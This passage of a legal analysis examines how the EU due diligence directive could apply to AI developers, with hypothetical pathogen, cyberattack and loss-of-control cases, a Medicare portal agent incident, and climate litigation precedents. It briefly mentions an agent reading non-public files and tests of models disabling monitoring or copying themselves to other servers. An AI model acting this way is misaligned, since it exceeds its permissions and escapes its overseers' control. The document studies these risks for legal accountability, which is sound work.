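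### Customers and online services

On the sales side, the chain includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a company's product, and only if business partners do this work for the company or on its behalf. The European Commission gives the example of a shop that sells a manufacturer's clothes. What customers do with the clothes is outside the chain.

The law covers services even less. The Council's 2024 recitals state that the chain of activities should not include downstream partners' activities related to a company's services. A business that subscribes to the hypothetical developer's model is a business partner, because the two have a commercial agreement about the service. But the subscriber's use of the model isn't distribution, transport or storage, and the model is arguably a service anyway. The person who asks for help with a pathogen and the criminals who plan a cyberattack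 therefore act outside the chain.

Whether a model is a product or a service could matter when another company handles it. Suppose a developer gives a copy of its model's weights to a cloud company, which stores them and sells access on the developer's behalf. If the model is a product, the cloud company seems to be storing and distributing it, so the developer must consider whether that company protects the weights and checks its customers, which it wouldn't have to do if the model were a service. The directive doesn't define "product", but the case for calling a model one is stronger when customers download the weights and run them on their own machines.

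The chain also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of export-controlled products once a government has authorised their export. If governments placed the weights of the most capable models under export control, this exception could remove the distribution of those models from the directive. The Council's 2024 recitals note that export law already deals with dangerous uses, but permission to send weights to a distributor wouldn't necessarily ensure that the distributor kept them safe for years afterwards.

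### Harm to users and the company's own design

A customer's conduct is outside the chain of activities, but a harm that occurs when the customer uses a product may result from a choice the company made when designing it. It is hard to say whether such a harm is one "arising from their own operations" under Article 8. If it is, the company must look for it.

The European Commission's 2024 answers support this broad reading. The Commission explains, when discussing harm from the use of products and services, that companies must identify harm linked to their own operations and make the necessary changes, including to design. BSR applies this to AI systems that give biased results or breach people's privacy, and to companies that sell surveillance software to likely persecutors. The 2026 amendment didn't change the definition of the chain of activities or the reference to design practices, so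 the Commission's explanation is still relevant, but it isn't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

The narrow reading relies on what lawmakers refused to include. During the final negotiations, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* called for a duty covering the design, sale, deployment and use of technology "by themselves or others". The organisation argued that many of the technology sector's most severe risks arise after the sale, and that due diligence would still be needed alongside the AI Act. It wanted companies to consider harmful uses before dealing with high-risk clients. Gabrielle Holly of the Danish Institute for Human Rights also argued for covering the full value chain, since a product or service can affect people's rights after it has left the company. Lawmakers nevertheless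 kept the directive's downstream coverage narrow. A developer could argue that a court shouldn't interpret the word "operations" to include duties that campaigners had failed to obtain.

Wording elsewhere in the directive partly supports each side. The definition of stakeholders includes people whose rights a company's "products, services and operations" could directly affect. This suggests that lawmakers had harm from products in mind, but the definition also distinguishes products from operations.

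The broad reading seems better overall because it leaves the limit on the sales side with a purpose, which is to determine whose conduct a company must investigate. A developer wouldn't have to visit its customers' offices or audit their use of the model, but it would have to examine its own decisions. Before a release, it would assess how people might foreseeably misuse the model and whether its filters could stop them. Under the narrow reading, a company that sold a model with filters it knew to be useless would have no duty to consider the consequences, even though it alone decided to sell. The reference to design practices would then mean almost nothing for products whose main dangers appear in use.

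When a model runs on the developer's servers, generating harmful instructions is also arguably one of the developer's own operations, even if the user's later work in a laboratory is not. Unlike a knife manufacturer, which does nothing at the moment someone misuses its knife, the invented developer uses its own computers to answer a subscriber's question about a pathogen. It can also monitor the account and cut it off. This argument does not apply if people download the weights and run the model themselves, which leaves only the developer's decisions to design the model in a certain way and to release it.

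The dispute matters greatly for the weapon and cyberattack cases but hardly at all for an internal loss of control. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by including an example about software or AI design in its guidelines. In its reply to the consultation, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU accepted practical examples of harm only if they were expressly non-binding and didn't expand the directive. The Commission's questions about how companies should identify harm are mainly about suppliers, audits and tracking goods, so an AI example may not be a priority.

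### An agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions on its own, such as browsing websites and running programs. The CSDDD's duties had not begun, so the incident could not have breached them. Suppose that a similar incident happens after July 2029, that the directive covers OpenAI by then, and that reading the files counts as a harm to the people they concern.

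If OpenAI's own staff were training or testing the agent, the incident would arise from the company's own operations. The duty to examine those operations applies regardless of who is harmed, so it would apply even though the portal was in Australia and the Australian authorities had no contract with OpenAI. A supervisory authority could ask whether OpenAI had considered that its agents might enter other people's systems, and whether it had restricted their internet access to prevent this. If a contractor had run the test for OpenAI, its work would probably count as development of the service and belong to the supply side.

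The answer would be less certain if a customer had given the agent its instructions. Those instructions would be outside the chain of activities, and on the narrow reading OpenAI would have no duty to look for the harm. On the broad reading, OpenAI would have to examine whether the agent's design made such intrusions likely. If the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the authority could also argue that OpenAI's own computers had carried out each step. The authority would have a weaker case against a developer if a customer had downloaded and changed the agent.

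The practical difference between an internal test and a customer's task could be small, since the same model might behave the same way in both. If a developer had to assess the danger a model posed in internal tests, it would already have most of the information it needed to protect the public from the released version, and it could hardly claim later that the danger had been unforeseeable.

### A carmaker that buys a model

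The directive can also affect a developer indirectly, through customers it covers. Suppose a German carmaker with 100,000 employees and a turnover of EUR 50 billion pays the invented developer EUR 20 million a year for a model that powers the voice assistant in its cars. The developer's work on the model relates to the carmaker's product, so the developer belongs to the supply side of the carmaker's chain, like a tyre maker.

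The same would be true if the developer were Mistral or a young American company with few EU sales. Linklaters expects companies covered by the directive to pass many of its demands on to suppliers that aren't covered, through questionnaires, codes of conduct, audit rights and regular reports. This could be the main way the directive reaches smaller developers.

If its initial scoping pointed to AI suppliers, the carmaker would examine the developer in depth. The limits on questioning smaller partners would apply, so the carmaker might have to rely on published safety tests. The developer could generally refuse to reveal trade secrets, unless the information was essential for identifying harm and the carmaker could justify its request. The developer would never have to disclose classified information, which could include some government tests of its models.

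The carmaker could then ask the developer to promise in the contract that it will test each new version for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. An independent expert could check whether the developer kept that promise.

This route has serious weaknesses. The carmaker may know little about AI safety, and it may look for severe harm first in cobalt mines and steelworks. Linklaters names electronics, mining and textiles among the sectors that should expect close scrutiny, but it doesn't mention software or AI. The carmaker also has little influence, since its EUR 20 million is 0.25% of the developer's worldwide turnover of EUR 8 billion. If 100 customers of the same size acted together, they would account for a quarter of that turnover. The directive can require such cooperation, but someone would have to organise it.

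The carmaker's duty is also limited to activities connected with its own products. It would cover the training and security of the model in the cars. It would probably not cover a more powerful model the developer used only for internal research, because that model contributes nothing to the assistant. It might not even cover a model the carmaker used for general office work, since the link with making cars would be weak.

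If the carmaker used a model it had downloaded for free, it might have no commercial agreement with the developer. The developer could still count as an indirect business partner, because its work relates to the carmaker's product. But the developer would lose no revenue if the carmaker stopped using the model, which would be the carmaker's only real option.

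## Whether an AI catastrophe counts as an adverse impact

Even in its own operations, a developer only has to look for the harms that the CSDDD recognises. The directive calls these adverse impacts and divides them into human rights impacts and environmental impacts.

Under Article 3(1)(c) of the European Union's amended text, an adverse human rights impact is "an impact on persons resulting from" an abuse of a human right. The right must come from one of two lists in the Annex. The first contains 16 rights and prohibitions, and any harm that results from an abuse of one of them counts. The second is a list of treaties, including the two UN covenants of 1966, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. A right that appears only in those treaties counts if it meets three further conditions:

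- a company or other legal entity is able to abuse the right;
- the abuse directly impairs an interest that the treaties protect;
- the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk to the right, given its business, its sector and the places where it operates.

The directive also covers potential impacts and sets no minimum probability for them. A developer therefore can't dismiss an AI-enabled pandemic merely because one has never happened or because the chance is one in 1,000.

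### The right to life

The first entry in the Annex is the right to life, as protected by Article 6(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. That article requires the law to protect everyone's life and prohibits depriving anyone of it "arbitrarily". The Annex gives one non-exhaustive example of an abuse, in which security guards protecting a company's property kill someone because the company failed to instruct or control them.

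This example is useful for AI because the company was at fault even though it didn't intend the death and somebody else fired the gun. Its fault was to put something dangerous to work without proper control. A developer would do something similar if it let a powerful model run internally with weak safeguards.

The most detailed guide to Article 6 is *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018 by the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the covenant. The Committee rejects a narrow reading of the right and defines deprivation of life as intentional "or otherwise foreseeable and preventable" fatal harm, caused by an act or an omission. States can violate the right even if nobody dies. They must protect people from all reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private persons and companies. For example, they must supervise private hospitals and transport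 companies. They must also ensure that companies based in their territory don't endanger lives abroad in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

Some of the Committee's examples come close to the AI cases. It tells states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups, and to plan where necessary for "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". It also opposes autonomous weapons unless their use has been shown to comply with the right to life.

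All these duties fall on states, however, and the Committee's comments don't bind courts. The United Nations' interpretive guide on the corporate responsibility to respect human rights says that treaties generally impose no direct legal obligations on companies, so a court would have to adapt a rule written for governments. The Council of the European Union's 2024 recitals say only that "abuse" should follow international human rights law. A court could sensibly hold that a company abuses the right to life when its act or omission causes deaths it could have foreseen and prevented.

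The Committee interprets "arbitrary" broadly to include unreasonable and disproportionate conduct as well as illegal conduct. A developer might argue that an accidental death is not arbitrary, but releasing a model with filters that the developer knows are useless, in order to beat a competitor by six months, would probably count as arbitrary.

### Harms the lists leave out

A catastrophe would also injure people without killing them. Adults who survived a pandemic with permanent lung damage would have to rely mainly on the right to health in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The Annex's first list contains a general right to health only for children, so the three extra conditions would apply to adults' claims. A developer that had tested whether its model could help with pathogens would struggle to deny that it could foresee the risk.

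Financial loss is a bigger gap in the definition because neither covenant contains a general right to property. If a cyberattack erased EUR 1 trillion of savings, the loss alone might not be an adverse human rights impact, although it would become one if people could no longer afford food or housing and the extra conditions were met. An attack that shut down hospitals and killed 50 patients would fit the definition much more easily.

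AI systems might also take control of important institutions without killing anyone. The most relevant right would then be the right to take part in public affairs, which is in the civil and political covenant but not on the first list. A developer could argue that only a state can abuse this right. But the UN guide says that companies can affect virtually every human right, even the right to a fair trial.

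The environmental definition adds little. It covers breaches of specific rules on matters such as mercury, hazardous waste, the ozone layer and pollution from ships. It also covers measurable environmental degradation that harms people, for example by polluting their drinking water. The 2024 recitals mention epidemics, but only those that result from environmental degradation, and a pathogen built in a laboratory could cause an epidemic without it.

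The closest match is an obligation to avoid or minimise harm to biodiversity, including under the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on living modified organisms. The protocol's definition of an organism includes viruses, so the protocol could apply to an engineered pathogen. But it mainly deals with biodiversity, and the person who made and released the virus would be breaking its rules, rather than the AI developer. A cyberattack on a chemical plant could cause the kind of pollution the directive prohibits, though again someone other than the developer would have caused it most directly.

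Even for ordinary pollution, Van den Berghe and colleagues expect companies to interpret the environmental definition in different ways because it is complex. They want national laws to remove or clarify words such as "measurable" and "substantially". These changes could help with the water consumption of data centres, but they would make almost no difference to the three catastrophe cases.

### Accidents and other people's crimes

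The word "abuse" is probably the developer's best defence. Under the UN guide's definition, which does not use the word, an adverse human rights impact occurs when an action removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy their rights. That would include any death the developer's conduct caused. Bueno and colleagues warn that "abuse" suggests a state's breach of duty and could unintentionally raise the threshold for the harms companies must look for.

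Losing control of an AI system would normally be an accident, but negligence seems to be enough for an abuse under the directive. The Annex protects safe working conditions, and its example of badly controlled guards involves carelessness. If an abuse had to be deliberate, the directive would miss many of the disasters that led people to demand due-diligence laws, such as the unintended collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh in 2013, which killed more than 1,100 people, mostly garment workers.

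A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still lose control of a model. Losing control in this way may not be an abuse, but the developer couldn't use that argument to avoid assessing the danger, because it has to study what could go wrong to know which precautions are reasonable.

In the weapon case, the person who spreads the pathogen clearly abuses other people's right to life. Article 3 doesn't specify who must commit the abuse. On a literal reading, anyone's abuse is enough if the harm arises from an activity the directive covers. A stricter reading would require the developer itself to commit an abuse, such as selling access after its own tests had shown that the filters failed.

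These two readings give the same result for a reckless developer but differ for one whose strong safeguards a skilled attacker might defeat. On the literal reading, the developer must keep looking for that danger and take appropriate measures, which it may already be doing. On the stricter reading, the danger isn't an adverse impact, so the developer could stop testing without breaching the directive. That would be strange, because the safeguards may stay strong only while someone keeps testing them.

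The UN guide's examples distinguish between contributing to harm and being only linked to it. In one example, an internet company contributes to harm by giving a government data about its users, which the government then uses to prosecute dissidents. In another, clinics use scanners to identify and abort female foetuses, and the scanners' manufacturer may be only linked to the harm. A model that a customer misuses resembles the scanner if the developer did nothing to make the misuse easier. The CSDDD covers linked harm only if a business partner in the company's chain of activities causes it, and customers are outside that chain. If a court compared the model to a scanner, the developer would probably have no duty to act.

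The comparison is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can refuse a request. Answering a request for help with a pathogen looks more like the internet company's decision to hand over data.

The cyberattack could also begin with a theft. Criminals who copied the model's weights from a poorly protected server would have no commercial relationship with the developer, so they couldn't be its business partners. The harm would then have to count as one the developer caused itself, which is possible even if outsiders also cause it. Weak security is a failure of control much like the one in the Annex's example, so the developer would be in a worse position than if a customer had tricked a well-protected model.

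### Unknown victims and foreseeable dangers

Nobody can identify in advance the people who would die in a future pandemic, which could matter because some human rights cases concern threats to particular people. The UN Human Rights Committee cites one such case, Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), in which the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life.

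The European Court of Human Rights later took a broader view of dangerous activities in Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004). A methane explosion at a rubbish tip had killed 39 people living nearby, two years after experts warned of the danger. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life, although nobody could have known in advance which residents would die. The European Convention on Human Rights isn't among the treaties in the directive's Annex, so these judgments are only a guide.

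Under the CSDDD, the severity of a harm depends partly on the number of individuals who "may be affected", which makes sense only if a company can count people it cannot name. People who will never be born because of a catastrophe are harder to include, since it is hard to call their absence an "impact on persons". But human extinction would be the most severe harm possible even if only the roughly eight billion people alive today counted.

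The directive expressly requires foreseeability for some rights, but not for the right to life, which is on the first list in its annex. Foreseeability still matters because it is part of the UN Human Rights Committee's definition of deprivation of life, and because Article 10 covers only potential harm that the company identified or should have identified.

A developer's own publications could be important evidence. Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. A company that has published such a finding can hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable. It could argue that failing to rule out a danger isn't the same as expecting it, but a harm can be reasonably foreseeable without being likely, and developers don't add costly safeguards against dangers they consider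 fanciful.

A developer would still gain little by publishing nothing, because under the 2024 recitals publicly available information can also give a company reason to believe that new risks exist. A competitor's test results or an international scientific review could serve as a warning. Publication can also help the company if it shows that the company assessed the danger carefully and had good reasons for considering it small.

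Foreseeability is harder to establish for loss of control, since experts disagree about whether it could happen. A court would probably look at the particular system. If the developer's own tests had shown a model disabling its monitoring or copying itself to another server, the developer would have a specific reason to investigate, even if experts disagreed about the risk in general.

### Proving that the model made a difference

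An authority that acts before a model's release needs to show only that the model could lead to harm, while victims who claim compensation afterwards have to show that it did. Bueno and colleagues explain that when the directive still had common liability rules, victims had to prove that the company's failure to prevent or end the harm had caused their damage. National law now sets the standard of liability, and it normally requires similar proof.

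Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5% chance of making a pathogen with textbooks and a search engine, and that an AI model raises this to 20%. Of every 20 attackers who succeed with the model, five would have succeeded anyway and 15 would not, so there is a 75% chance that a given successful attack would have failed without the model. If the model raises the chance only from 15% to 20%, that figure is 25%. Victims might win the first case and lose the second in a court that asks whether the model more likely than not caused the harm. German judges normally have to be convinced that it did, so even 75% could be too low in a German court.

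The victims must also connect the damage to something the developer did wrong. If the developer had left out a filter, the victims would need evidence that the filter would have stopped this attacker. The developer might reply that the attacker would have used a competitor's model instead.

The best evidence would be the log of the attacker's prompts and the model's outputs. The developer may have this log if the model ran on its servers, but not if the attacker downloaded the weights. Investigators may also never find the attacker. Scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began, and victims of an engineered pandemic could face the same uncertainty.

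The *Transposition guide for the CSDDD* from FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, recommends reversing part of the burden of proof. Once victims had credible evidence linking the harm to the company's operations, the company would have to prove that it had taken appropriate measures. This would make it easier to show fault, but victims of a pandemic would still need evidence linking it to the model, which may be the hardest part.

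Causation should be simpler in a loss-of-control case that begins inside the company, because no outsider independently decides to do harm. Investigators would still have to identify the system responsible, and its logs might be incomplete or altered.

### Ranking a rare catastrophe against a common injury

Article 9 gives no formula for combining severity and likelihood, so the ranking depends on the method a company chooses. For example, a company might have to rank the model release discussed earlier, which has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, against a supplier's unguarded machines, which have a 95% chance of injuring 100 workers over the next year. Two of the four methods below put the pandemic first.

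| Method | Pandemic | Factory injuries | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the number of people by the probability | 10,000 expected deaths | 95 expected injuries | Pandemic |
| Rank by severity, then by likelihood | 10 million deaths | 100 injuries | Pandemic |
| Rank by likelihood, then by severity | 0.1% | 95% | Injuries |
| Score each from 1 to 5 and multiply | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Injuries |

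Multiplying the number of people harmed by the probability of harm ranks the pandemic well above the injuries. Even if an injury counted as much as a death, the injuries would rank first only if the chance of a pandemic were below about one in 105,000. If ten injuries counted as much as one death, that threshold would be about one in a million.

The last method resembles the scoring charts that many companies use in risk management. It ranks the injuries first because its severity scale is so short. If a chart gives its highest severity score to any accident with more than ten deaths, 50 deaths and 10 million deaths receive the same score. This is hard to reconcile with the directive, which requires the company to consider how many people may be affected.

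The UN guide supports giving severity more weight, describing it as "the predominant factor" for human rights risks. It says probability may help decide the order of action in some circumstances. The 2024 recitals recommend the guide to companies assessing harm, but Article 9 lists severity and likelihood without ranking them. A developer that gave likelihood equal weight would therefore be following the article's text.

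Death is also irreversible. According to the guide, compensation reduces severity only if it can restore people to their previous situation, and no payment can do that for the dead. A company can't offset a failure to respect rights in one area with benefits in another, so a developer couldn't subtract the lives its model might save through medical research from the 10,000 expected deaths.

The one in 1,000 figure is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has enough experience of such disasters to measure their probability. If the developer's experts gave estimates between one in 100 and one in a million, the expected number of deaths would range from 100,000 to ten. A company that wanted to rank the pandemic last could choose the lowest estimate. An authority would have to check how the company reached its figure, including whether it had ignored higher estimates from its own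 staff.

Companies could also exclude a rare catastrophe before the ranking begins. Article 8 requires an in-depth assessment only of the areas where harm is "most likely to occur and most severe". If an area must meet both conditions separately, a pandemic fails the first. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A timid step forward in the fight against corporate human rights abuse* similarly questions whether companies will see violations of trade union rights as most likely and most severe, and whether an authority would object if they didn't.

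Requiring a harm to be both likely and severe would exclude many familiar dangers as well. Mine dams rarely fail, but when one collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, in 2019, about 270 people died. A due-diligence law that let a mining company ignore its dams would make little sense. It seems better to judge likelihood and severity together, so that a very severe harm can qualify as an adverse impact even if it is unlikely.

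### The case for coverage and the case against

One argument for coverage is that the directive's text is broad. According to the 2024 recitals, it aims to "comprehensively cover human rights", and its definition of adverse impact doesn't exclude any technology or set an upper limit on the harm. It would be odd if a company had to prevent an untrained guard from killing one person but could ignore a danger its own product posed to millions. Legal researchers already apply the directive to less extreme AI harms. *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), argues that large providers of high-risk AI should consult workers as part of their due diligence.

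The argument against counting an AI catastrophe as an adverse impact is that lawmakers had other harms in mind. Bueno and colleagues describe the listed rights as tailored to corporate conduct, and most of them concern work, land and pollution. Applying the list to mass murder by a stranger would depend on a UN comment about the duties of states. A developer could add that companies should be able to tell from a law what they can be fined for. The EU also adopted the AI Act on the same day as the CSDDD, 13 June 2024, which suggests that it meant the AI Act to deal with AI's largest dangers. BIICL expects companies to argue that complying with the more specific AI law is enough, and considers the relationship between the two laws unclear.

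The text supports coverage more strongly than its legislative history does. Courts can apply general words to dangers that lawmakers didn't foresee, and the right to life is one of the most general legal rights. A loss of control caused by careless internal testing seems to meet the definition of an adverse impact. Releasing a system that the developer knows is unsafe also seems to meet it, if harm from customers' use can count as arising from the developer's own operations. The case for coverage is much weaker when a skilled criminal defeats good safeguards, because it is hard to identify anything the developer did that amounts to an abuse.

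### What only a court can settle

Only the EU's Court of Justice can decide for all member states whether "abuse" requires fault, whether a stranger's crime is enough, and whether a harm must be both likely and severe before a company has to assess it in depth. It could also decide whether Article 9 allows a company to put a likely injury ahead of an unlikely catastrophe.

A case on whether an AI catastrophe counts as an adverse impact would probably begin with a developer challenging an authority's order or fine. The national court could ask the Court of Justice to interpret the directive, and a court of last instance would normally have to do so when the answer was unclear and mattered to the case. The national court would then apply that interpretation to the evidence, including the developer's test results. Rules on proving causation in compensation claims would still differ between countries.

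The duties begin in July 2029, and the Court of Justice usually takes more than a year to answer a national court's question. A ruling is therefore unlikely before 2031. Until the Court rules, developers and authorities will have to act on their own reading of the definition of "adverse impact".

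## Climate as a precedent for a duty covering a worldwide risk

Nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular steelworks, so climate change fits badly into a law that requires each company to look for the harm it causes. The 2024 text of the CSDDD dealt with climate change in a separate article, which required companies to plan towards a shared goal. The Omnibus I Directive deleted that article before any company had to comply with it. The CSDDD's annex covers other worldwide problems, such as damage to the ozone layer, by listing rules from existing treaties, without requiring a plan for the whole business. Courts in the Netherlands and France have had to decide to what extent more general duties cover climate change.

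### The former Article 22

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) required the companies it covered to "adopt and put into effect" a transition plan. The plan had to aim, through best efforts, to make the company's business model and strategy compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C, in line with the 2015 Paris Agreement. It also had to fit the EU's goal of climate neutrality by 2050. Each plan had to contain:

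- targets for 2030 and for every fifth year up to 2050, based on conclusive scientific evidence;
- the main actions for reaching them, including changes to the company's products where appropriate;
- the investment and funding behind those actions, with figures;
- the role of the company's management and supervisory bodies.

The company had to update the plan every 12 months and describe its progress towards the targets.

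Where appropriate, the targets had to cover scope 1 emissions, from the company's own sites and vehicles; scope 2 emissions, from producing the energy it buys; and scope 3 emissions, from the rest of its value chain, including customers' use of its products. An oil company's plan could therefore have had to cover the petrol that motorists burn, although customers' conduct lies outside the directive's chain of activities. The hypothetical AI developer would have had to plan for emissions from the electricity its data centres use, but not for the dangers of its models.

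### Carrying out a plan and reaching its targets

A hypothetical steelmaker emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year. It plans to cut that to 6 million by 2030 by replacing two coal-fired furnaces with ones that run on hydrogen.

If the steelmaker had no plan, it would be in breach. Elbert de Jong, a law professor at Utrecht University, explains in BIICL's *The Shell Case and the Corporate Climate Transition Plan Obligation* that adopting a plan with reduction targets was an obligation of result, while carrying it out was an obligation of means. If the steelmaker published the plan but never ordered the furnaces, without a good reason, it would have broken the duty to put the plan into effect. If it built both furnaces but its hydrogen supplier went bankrupt, and emissions fell only to 7.5 million tonnes, it would have missed its target but probably still complied. Under the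 directive's recital 73, circumstances might leave a company unable to reach a target where this was "no longer reasonable".

Enforcement was weaker than the duty. The article on supervisory powers required authorities to supervise the plan's "adoption and design", so they would have checked whether the steelmaker's plan contained targets but not necessarily whether it had bought the furnaces. De Jong expected civil courts to enforce the rest, at least in the Netherlands.

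### The case for a separate article and the case for deleting it

The directive defines environmental harm mainly through a list of treaties that doesn't include the Paris Agreement. Without Article 22, a company could argue that its ordinary due diligence didn't cover greenhouse gases. The CSRD didn't fill this gap, because it requires companies to report a transition plan if they have one, but not to follow it.

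In May 2025, 31 legal scholars defended Article 22 in an open letter (Agostini, Alogna and colleagues, 2025, *Legal Scholars Concerned about the Weakening of Article 22 CSDDD*). They argued that a common duty would create a level playing field and that the EU would probably miss its climate targets without one. The Commission had just proposed to drop the words "put into effect" from the article and require only a plan "including implementing actions". The scholars objected that companies could then comply through paperwork alone, and that they might end up in court for publishing promises they didn't keep.

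The legislators went further and deleted the whole article. The recitals in the European Parliament's text of December 2025 call the provisions disproportionate, mainly because of the administrative burden on companies and authorities, and say they could lead to legal uncertainty. The administrative argument is rather weak, because a company that reported a plan under the CSRD already counted as having adopted one and would not have had to write a second. Building new furnaces costs far more than writing a plan, but that is a cost of cutting emissions rather than of administration.

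The argument about uncertainty is stronger. There was no agreed way to work out one company's share of a worldwide effort, and even de Jong, who opposed weakening the article, couldn't say exactly how a court should judge whether a company's targets were high enough. But deleting the article leaves the question to national judges, and Agostini and colleagues listed pending climate cases against TotalEnergies, ENI, Volkswagen, BNP Paribas and ING.

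Opponents of removing or weakening the duty also relied on international law. The International Court of Justice had advised in July 2025 that states must regulate private emitters, and ClientEarth's *The Omnibus I Negotiations in light of the ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2025) argued that either change would therefore put the EU and its member states in breach of their obligations. That argument probably goes too far, because states have a wide choice of means and could instead cut corporate emissions through carbon prices or industrial permits.

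Some duties may have survived the deletion. Çalık's *From Statute to Courtroom* argues that the obligation has moved into disclosure rules and litigation, since investors and courts may treat a published plan as a commitment. A company can avoid much of this exposure by not publishing a plan. Çalık also cites an argument that the words "harmful emissions" in the directive's annex cover greenhouse gases. Van den Berghe and colleagues want national laws to clarify that environmental degradation includes climate-related impacts, which suggests that the directive's text leaves this uncertain. The amended directive expressly leaves national climate law unaffected, except for general due-diligence obligations, so claims under ordinary negligence law can continue.

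### Milieudefensie v Shell

The Dutch environmental organisation Milieudefensie sued Shell under the unwritten duty of care, the general rule in Dutch law that people and companies must take proper care not to harm others. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030.

On 12 November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order but held that companies like Shell still have a duty to limit their CO2 emissions, even if no regulation expressly says so. Human rights don't normally bind companies directly, but the court used them, together with non-binding international guidelines, to decide what a careful company would do.

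However, the court would not set a percentage for the emissions of Shell's customers. According to de Jong, it reasoned that no legislation contained reduction targets for individual companies, that the 45% was a worldwide figure that didn't show what a single company or sector had to do, and that the science on the right figure for oil and gas was too uncertain.

Milieudefensie might have answered the last point with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for doing nothing. The court accepted that the principle can help to define a company's duty, but only where the effects of an activity are uncertain, whereas here the required standard was unclear. De Jong considers this distinction too narrow, since uncertainty about a danger usually includes uncertainty about how to respond. He also finds it remarkable that the court didn't set even a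 minimum target.

The case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard both sides on 22 May 2026. Before the hearing, Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, said the appeal judges should have accepted the range of scientific estimates as reasonable and picked a figure within it (Duurzaam Ondernemen, *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*). Dutch courts had done this in an earlier case against the government. *Shell vs Milieudefensie* (Head Topics) reports that judges at the hearing asked how Milieudefensie had arrived at 45%, and that a ruling is expected in spring 2027. The case was still pending on 13 October 2026 (Donovan, 2026, *Big Oil on Trial*).

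### France's duty of vigilance

France relies on a statute rather than an unwritten rule like the one in the Netherlands. The 2017 law requires large French companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights and fundamental freedoms, people's health and safety, and the environment.

Unlike the CSDDD, the French law has no annex of listed rights. Serious harm to health is enough, so a person with lung damage from an engineered virus would not have to show that somebody had "abused" a listed right. This would remove several of the difficulties in applying the CSDDD to AI. But the harm must still result from the activities of the company, its subsidiaries, or certain suppliers and subcontractors. The law also applies only to groups with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, so it does not cover Mistral, which is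 far too small.

The main test of how the law applies to a worldwide risk is a case environmental groups brought against TotalEnergies in 2020, which the City of Paris later joined. They wanted the company to stop new oil and gas projects and, by 2030, cut oil production by 37% and gas production by 25%. TotalEnergies replied that the law didn't cover global warming and that it had no control over its customers. The public prosecutor partly agreed, warning against too broad a duty to protect.

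On 25 June 2026 the Paris Judicial Court found TotalEnergies' plan incomplete because it left out customers' emissions, which came to 335 million tonnes in 2025. Boursorama's *TotalEnergies sommé par la justice de prendre en compte ses émissions indirectes* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that producing oil and gas has an "inherent link" to burning them. The court gave the company six months to add these emissions, and measures concerning them, to the plan. It refused to order production cuts or set a target because the law did not let a judge take the company's place.

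TotalEnergies has appealed, arguing again that climate change and customers' activities are both outside the law. It points out that the CSDDD doesn't cover customers either, and warns that car, aircraft and defence companies would face the same problem (Offshore's *TotalEnergies appeals Paris court ruling on climate change obligations*, 2026). The appeal doesn't suspend the order, and the court will review the new plan in January 2027. The revision may not change much in practice, because TotalEnergies says in its *Duty of Vigilance* that it will draw on what it already publishes in its sustainability report.

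France could also narrow the law itself. The amended CSDDD expressly allows member states to adjust their existing due-diligence laws, especially their scope, to match the directive.

Both courts accepted that a general duty can cover a worldwide risk but declined to say how far the company must reduce it. A French judge who won't forbid a new oil field would probably not forbid a new AI model under the same law, but might well order a developer to add misuse to its plan. The developer could argue, as TotalEnergies could not, that the link between selling its product and the harm is less "inherent", because hardly any of a model's users want to make a weapon, whereas nearly all fuel is burnt. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers has more control over each use than an oil company has over how motorists use its fuel.

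### How far the analogy with AI goes

Emissions are easy to measure compared with the danger of an AI model. A tonne of CO2 has the same effect wherever it comes from, and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes cause about 0.45 °C of warming. On that basis, the 335 million tonnes from TotalEnergies' customers add roughly 0.00015 °C. No comparable method converts an AI model's test results into expected deaths. A developer can measure how often testers get past the model's filters, but that shows only part of the danger.

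Experience doesn't correct the estimates quickly either. If a developer's models have a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of ten years passing without one is 90%. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the chance is 99.9%. An authority would therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about which estimate was right, whereas it can see from one year's accounts whether a steelmaker's emissions fell.

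Climate policy also has an agreed goal of 1.5 °C, which governments accepted in a treaty, and the EU has legally committed itself to cutting emissions by at least 55% by 2030. No treaty sets a tolerable chance of an AI catastrophe. The Shell case shows that even an agreed worldwide goal may not be enough, since the appeal judges couldn't turn it into a figure for one company. Cox's idea of choosing a number within the scientific range would be harder to apply to AI because experts' estimates can vary so much. In the earlier pandemic example, the highest estimate was 10,000 times the lowest.

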